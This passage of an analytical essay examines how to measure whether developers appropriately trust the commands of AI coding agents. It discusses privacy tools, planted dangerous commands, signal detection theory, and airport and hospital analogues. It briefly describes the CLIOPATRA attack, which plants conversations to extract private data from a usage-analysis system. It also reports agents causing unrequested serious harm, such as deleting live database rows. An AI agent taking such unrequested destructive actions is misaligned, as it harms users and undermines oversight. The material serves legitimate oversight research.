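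The losses probably weren't spread evenly. Between the two weakest settings, the number of summaries fell by only 11%, but the topic score fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically excluded some kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. The remaining summaries read well, and an AI judge rated them above Clio-style summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. An analyst could therefore have a readable report that leaves out most of the unusual behaviour.

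Urania's guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, so it doesn't fully protect a user with hundreds of them. Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google's later use of Urania on real requests to create and edit images.

*SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, points out another limitation of earlier methods, which mostly publish each attribute separately. They could show that 30% of users are experienced and that 97% of prompts end in approval, but not how often experienced users approve, and calibration depends on this kind of combination.

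### The case for keeping the protection

Agent sessions can contain passwords, customer records and unpublished plans, and removing names may not be enough to protect them. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats and found that an outsider who planted conversations could extract private details despite Clio's layers of protection. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but extremely difficult in practice, because an attacker wouldn't know when sampling would take place and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a very large amount of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that users' privacy then depends on the attack being impractical, and that only a formal guarantee would be enough.

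Studying trust also creates a risk for workers, because employers could use the same measures to score them. An employer who can match Claude Code's export to named staff could rank developers by how long they wait before approving a command or how often they refuse one. Clio's protections don't cover data in the employer's own systems. Vendors are also giving employers more information. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) describes reports that show organisations what work is happening with Claude and where.

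An employer has a legitimate interest in whether anyone is checking an agent that can delete customer data, but scoring individuals would be a poor way to find out. Suppose Nadia catches 80% of bad actions and Omar catches 60%, and each sees 10 bad actions in a year. Nadia has a 12% chance of catching 6 or fewer, and Omar has a 17% chance of catching 8 or more. Even a manager who knew exactly which actions were bad could rank them in the wrong order. Without that knowledge, the manager would have to rank them by waiting times and refusals, which people can change without becoming more careful. Nadia might wait ten seconds before each click and refuse a few harmless commands every week, which would also make the data useless for research.

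Results for a whole team or product are more reliable than results for one person, and they expose individuals less. To answer most questions about calibration, an analyst needs to know what kind of user approved a bad action and what they were working on, but not who they were. Privacy protection becomes a serious obstacle when it removes those details or prevents anyone from checking the labels.

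### Partial remedies

Software on the user's own computer could check whether the user reversed an approved edit the next day and send the company only a count. It could use files and project history that the company never sees. But someone has to choose the questions in advance, and errors would be hard to find. If each user's computer also adds its own noise, the total becomes much less precise. With 10,000 users and the noise from our earlier example, the standard deviation of the total is about 1,414, compared with 14 if a trusted company adds the noise once.

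Companies could also recruit panels of users who consent to closer study. Anthropic took a step toward this when it linked survey answers to Claude usage through its privacy-preserving system for the June report in the Economic Index series. Its privacy notice for research interviews also says that it may combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of their usage. A panel for studying trust could go further by asking people how often they expect the agent to make a mistake and letting researchers read the sessions that follow. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and they may check the agent's work more carefully than usual if they know researchers will read their sessions.

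A third option is secure access for outside researchers. In the spring 2026 pilot, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each chose their own questions for about 250,000 conversations, but Anthropic ran the analysis and gave them only aggregated results. The teams could test their questions on a public set of chats and compare Claude's answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude data, and Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the Claude conversations.

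A stricter version of secure access would let a few vetted researchers read a small random sample in a locked system and export only error rates. If they checked 400 API calls with no human involved, they could estimate the specificity behind the 73% figure to within about 5 percentage points. That would be precise enough to choose between the rows of the table above, but far too imprecise to correct an estimate of something that happens once in 1,000 sessions.

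## Tests with known answers, reviewed samples and randomised changes

Even an analyst who read every session might find too few bad actions to learn how users respond to them. A planted test deliberately adds a bad action, without having to run anything harmful.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic published such a test in August 2026 to support its change of default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

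Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a sampling error of about 2 percentage points either way. The other 86.4% directly measures *b*, the share of bad actions that people approve. The 97% approval rate had put almost no limits on the possible values of *b*.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused only 6 of the commands it allowed, so having them review those as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. This comparison covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked every command would score 100%, so we would also need to know how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode each stopped.

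The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. The drop could be due to fatigue, or the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Choosing the moment of the test at random would rule out the second explanation only if every tester stayed long enough to reach that moment, and the announcement doesn't describe how the moment was chosen.

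Developers at work might do better than the testers. They know their own code and, unlike the testers, could lose a week of work by approving a bad command. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because a low score for people makes auto mode look better. That doesn't make the count wrong, but outsiders could judge it more easily if Anthropic published the commands and the testers' answers to harmless prompts.

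### Estimating discrimination

Someone who refuses every command will catch all the dangerous ones, even if they can't tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates this ability from the willingness to refuse.

The theory assumes that each command gives the user some impression of danger, and that the user refuses if the impression is above a threshold. The impressions from harmless commands follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Those from dangerous commands follow the same curve, shifted towards greater danger by a distance called *d*′ ("d-prime"). If *d*′ is 0, the user can't tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

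Let *H* be the share of dangerous commands that people refuse and *F* the share of harmless ones. We write *z*(*p*) for the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area below it. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The experiment gives *H* = 0.136 but not *F*. The nearest substitute is the 3% of prompts that Claude Code's users refuse in ordinary work, since most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands:

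*z*(0.136) = −1.10

*z*(0.03) = −1.88

*d*′ = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

A *d*′ of 0.78 indicates poor discrimination between dangerous and harmless commands. A person who saw one of each would find the dangerous one more suspicious about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The estimate is rough because it combines two groups, paid testers and users at work. The testers' *d*′ would be 1.23 if they refused only 1% of harmless commands, and 0.55 if they refused 5%. Users also refuse harmless commands because they want the job done differently, which raises *F* and lowers *d*′ without any failure to recognise danger.

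Without *F*, we also can't tell why the refusal rate fell during sessions. If testers refused 3% of harmless commands throughout, *d*′ fell from 0.93 to 0.24, as if they had nearly stopped reading. But if that 3% fell to 0.5% late in a session, *d*′ stayed at 0.93. In that case, testers still recognised danger as well as before, but needed a stronger suspicion to stop the agent.

### How often the dangerous commands come

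Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats. The average player missed a third of the threats, a much smaller share than the 86% that Anthropic's testers missed.

Some players caught threats by blocking nearly everything. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, though it usually just deletes old build files.

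The players knew they were looking for threats, and about every third command was one. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for targets that appeared in either 50% or 1% of cases. They missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones.

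*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target but had no consistent effect on *d*′. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated. The drop in willingness was larger when people learned after each case whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare.

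A higher threshold for rare dangers can be entirely reasonable. Suppose Petra's *d*′ is 1.8. That is about the level of the people in Yan's experiment who had to decide on every action, since they refused 59.7% of overreaching actions and 5.9% of necessary ones. As in the earlier examples, a bad action costs Petra $50 and a mistaken refusal costs her $1. If a share *q* of commands are bad, she minimises her losses by placing her threshold at

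*d*′/2 + ln[(1 − *q*)/(50*q*)]/*d*′

The table shows the results.

| Share of commands that are bad | Bad commands Petra refuses | Harmless commands Petra refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 34%, as in the game | 99.7% | 82% |
| 1% | 70% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 0.5% |

Petra is equally skilled in all three rows, and each row shows the best she can do. She would look almost perfect in a test where a third of the commands were dangerous, but she might look careless in one where dangerous commands were as rare as in ordinary work. So a low catch rate doesn't prove that someone trusts the agent too much. We have to compare it with the best rate possible when dangerous commands are that rare.

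The rarity of dangerous commands probably doesn't fully explain why Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of them. Someone with Petra's *d*′ who refused 3% of harmless commands would catch about 47% of dangerous ones. The testers evidently found the commands harder to judge or didn't read them, though the two experiments used different people and very different actions.

People also don't always become stricter when bad actions are more common. In another of Yan's groups, an AI model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to the user, including all 7 overreaching ones. Overreaching actions therefore made up 70% of the prompts this group saw, compared with 39% for people who saw all 18. This group approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that this group was stricter. Ten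 prompts may be too few for someone to notice how often the agent oversteps.

Yan also checked some decisions against people's earlier wishes. Before the simulated day, participants said whether the agent should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. The group with standing rules later saw 56 prompts for overreaching actions that the same person had said the agent should never take, and approved 24. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details. Still, these cases fit the definition of a bad action used here, one the user would refuse if fully informed, better than cases where only the researcher judged the action bad.

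### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long used planted tests in live work. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. It records whether the security screener reports the item and, if so, immediately identifies it as a test.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied 1,199,838 of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software aimed to plant a threat in 2.9% of bags. When the tests were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave scores with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. As average scores rose towards the maximum, the same reliability came to require 189 tests per screener.

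From these results we can estimate how much a single test reveals about one person. If one test has reliability *r*, then *k* tests have reliability

*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For this to be 0.7 with 100 tests, *r* must be about 0.02. If developers differ about as much as screeners do, Anthropic's single test per person helps estimate a group average but is nearly useless for judging any one person. A developer who answered 100 prompts a day, 3% of them planted, would need about 33 working days to complete 100 tests.

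The airport scores partly predict how well screeners catch real threats. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. Screeners whose scores on projected threats were one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught projected threats more often than smuggled ones, so the scores overstate how well they detect real threats. The system also lacked usable data on false alarms, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate *d*′. A test of permission prompts could collect this data by planting both dangerous commands and harmless ones that look dangerous.

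Airport data also gives the fatigue explanation some support. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of screeners with a high workload. Their detection of projected threats fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on.

Planting tests can change the behaviour they measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. When students had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays.

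By analogy, a company that planted only dangerous deletions might make its users better at catching deletions but no better at noticing stolen passwords. Planted tests may also bring no benefit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve detection over having two people check each scan. An analyst who wants to know how people behave without tests should look mainly at each person's first test.

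### Rating the difficulty of a test

A catch rate also depends on how hard the planted commands are to recognise. Companies that send their staff fake phishing emails have the same problem when they count how many people click. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) argue in *A Phish Scale* that click rates should vary with how hard the email is to spot. The US standards agency NIST warns that a low click rate may only mean the emails were too easy to spot, which can create a false sense of security.

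The Phish Scale uses two factors to rate how hard a phishing email is to recognise (Dawkins and Jacobs, *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, 2023). The first is the number of visible warning signs, such as spelling mistakes, disguised links or threats. An email with fewer signs is harder to recognise. The second is how well the email fits the recipient's job and circumstances. For example, a fake invoice is more convincing to someone who regularly pays invoices.

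In Wauters's game, players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the computer. But they approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time. That command looks like a routine part of programming, although the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that it sent data to an outside server. A researcher could therefore get a catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 88% from the same players by choosing different commands. A company that reports an improvement from one year to the next should show that its tests were equally difficult.

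Anthropic calls its planted commands "clearly dangerous", which suggests that they were easy to recognise. If so, the 13.6% is more worrying. Difficulty ratings made before the experiment would be better evidence than this description.

Some commands have no single right answer. Players approved `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays a user's settings file, 45.9% of the time. Wauters notes that approving it is harmless for people who keep no passwords or keys in that file, but leaks them for people who do. A reviewer would have to know what was in the file to decide whether someone was right to approve the command.

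### Reviewing real decisions

Hospitals have reviewed similar decisions for years. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can override it. A high override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, since it could mean that doctors are careless or the warnings are poor.

Nanji and colleagues (2018) studied warnings at one hospital over three years, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019). Clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 warnings, or 73.3% of the total. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate, as judged by a physician and a pharmacist using criteria based on published guidelines.

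The share of overrides that the reviewers considered appropriate varied widely by type of warning. It was 98% for warnings about duplicate drugs, but only 2.2% for warnings that recommended a change because of the patient's kidney function. A hospital that saw only the overall rate might remove both kinds of warning or keep both. Similarly, users might be right to approve almost all of an AI agent's requests to run tests, but wrong to approve many of its requests to change a database. AHRQ PSNet cautions that the hospital used its own older system, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

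Reviewers can agree and still apply a questionable standard. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) examined 23 studies. Reviewers agreed closely, scoring 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yet the share of overridden drug-interaction alerts that they judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% between studies. The hospitals and their warnings differed, and the reviewers' criteria probably did too. Anyone who reviews agent sessions should publish their criteria and judge each approval by what the user could have known at the time.

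The result of a review also depends on how the sample was chosen. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports a review of eight random overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate. This was a good way to check whether the most frequent overriders were careless, but the result doesn't describe clinicians in general.

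To estimate *b* for permission prompts, reviewers need samples of both approvals and refusals. Suppose users approve 97,000 prompts and refuse 3,000, and reviewers examine 1,000 of each. They find 5 bad actions among the approvals and 100 among the refusals. That implies 485 bad actions approved and 300 refused, so

*b* = 485/(485 + 300) = 62%

The sample contains only 5 bad approvals, though, so from sampling error alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 79%. Reviewers could narrow this range by examining more of the approvals that involve deleting files or sending data, then adjusting the estimate for the oversampling.

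### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic reviewed real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 to compare manual approval with auto mode. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. An AI model then rated each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

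A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm at least this severe that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These sessions involved work with real consequences, unlike the experiment with paid testers. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and flagging alone could produce the difference. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each contain serious unrequested harm. The safety systems flag all of these along with many harmless sessions, so that 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions are flagged in total. The shares are then 63/1,000 = 6.3% and 63/2,625 = 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Flagging could also hide a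 larger difference. Anthropic could settle this by reporting harmful sessions as a share of all sessions in each mode.

Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when making high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who follow this advice do their most dangerous work in manual mode, which would raise that mode's rate of serious harm even if their reviews prevented a lot of damage. People who agree to share their data may also differ from other users, and the AI model's ratings could contain errors. Some of the harm in manual sessions may even have come from actions that a standing rule allowed without showing anyone a prompt.

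The experiment and the flagged sessions have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion, so auto mode probably stops more of the clearly dangerous commands than an inattentive user does. The evidence is much weaker on how auto mode compares with developers who review important changes to their own systems.

### Changing the prompts at random

If a company randomly assigns users to different conditions, their habits and choice of work can't systematically explain the results. Wu and colleagues' survey found that developers who give agents more autonomy also approve more actions without close review. Random assignment would help test whether one habit causes the other, which a survey can't show.

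Random changes can also test whether people adjust their checking to the risk. If they do, they should check more when the agent makes more mistakes and less when an action is easy to undo, but the number of prompts alone should make little difference. An agent can improve a lot and still be worth checking every time, as in Ana's case, so researchers should choose error rates both above and below the point where checking becomes worthwhile.

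A company could release a better model to randomly chosen users first, whereas making an agent worse on purpose would be hard to justify in live work. Changing what users see is easier. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make it clearer whether an action can be reversed, and a company could show that information to half its users. Ideally, those users would then spend more time on irreversible actions and less on the rest.

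An experiment is easier to interpret when it changes one thing at a time. Yan's groups differed in when people made decisions, which actions they saw and who set the rules, so the experiment can only compare the three designs as wholes. Yan also assigned the last recruits to a single group instead of at random, though the results were similar without them.

A feasible experiment could test whether people catch more dangerous commands when they see fewer prompts. Volunteer developers would use the agent in their own work for 20 days. One randomly chosen group would get about 100 prompts a day. In the other, an automated check would handle routine actions, leaving about 20 prompts a day. Everyone would receive four planted dangerous commands and four harmless ones that look similar, at random times. Researchers could then calculate *d*′ for each group without using a value of *F* measured in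 other people.

Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal of dangerous commands from 15% to 25%, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent tests needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.75)/(0.25 − 0.15)² ≈ 247

Four tests on one person aren't independent, because a careful person tends to do well on all of them. If the correlation between two tests on the same person is 0.2, the number of tests needed is multiplied by 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, which gives 395 tests, or about 100 people, per group. The airport data imply a correlation of only about 0.02, but developers probably differ from one another more than trained screeners do. Recruiting 250 people in all would allow for a fifth of them dropping out. To detect a rise of only 5 points, from 15% to 20%, each group would need about 360 people.

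Even this design can't fully explain an improvement. Four dangerous commands make up 0.2% of the prompts in the first group and 1% in the second, so people might do better with fewer prompts because they are less tired or because dangerous commands are less rare. To help separate these explanations, a third group could get 20 prompts a day with dangerous ones kept at 0.2%. But its members would see fewer than one test each on average, so the group would need about 310 people. A researcher studying fatigue would need to know the reason for the improvement, but a company deciding how often to prompt may not.

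The experiment described so far measures only what people do. To measure trust, researchers could ask participants at the start and end how many of the agent's next 1,000 commands they expect to be bad. They could compare the answers with the rate of bad commands in a reviewed sample of the agent's real commands, leaving out the planted ones.

### Planting tests in live work

A planted command in someone's own project can do harm even if it never runs. A developer who sees the agent apparently trying to upload her customer records may stop work and spend an hour investigating. The software should tell her it was a test as soon as she answers.

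Telling her also helps keep her view of the agent's reliability accurate. If 1 real command in 1,000 is bad and the researchers add 10 more, she will see 11 times as many bad commands as the agent proposes. Without being told, she might reasonably conclude that the agent is much less reliable than it is, and the study would have damaged the calibration it was meant to measure. But she will then expect more tests.

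People should agree to the tests beforehand. They can consent to receiving some fake prompts over the next month without knowing when or what kind, much as screeners know that their airport uses projected threats. They should also be able to pause the tests so that they don't have to deal with a fake emergency during a real one.

Training people who fail a test may backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a large experiment that sent employees fake phishing emails and directed some of those who clicked on a dangerous link to a voluntary training page. In the group with this training, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the group without it.

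Researchers should also keep individual results from employers, because a developer who missed every dangerous command in four tests might just have been unlucky. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for scores that have consequences for a person, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 tests per screener in each half-year.
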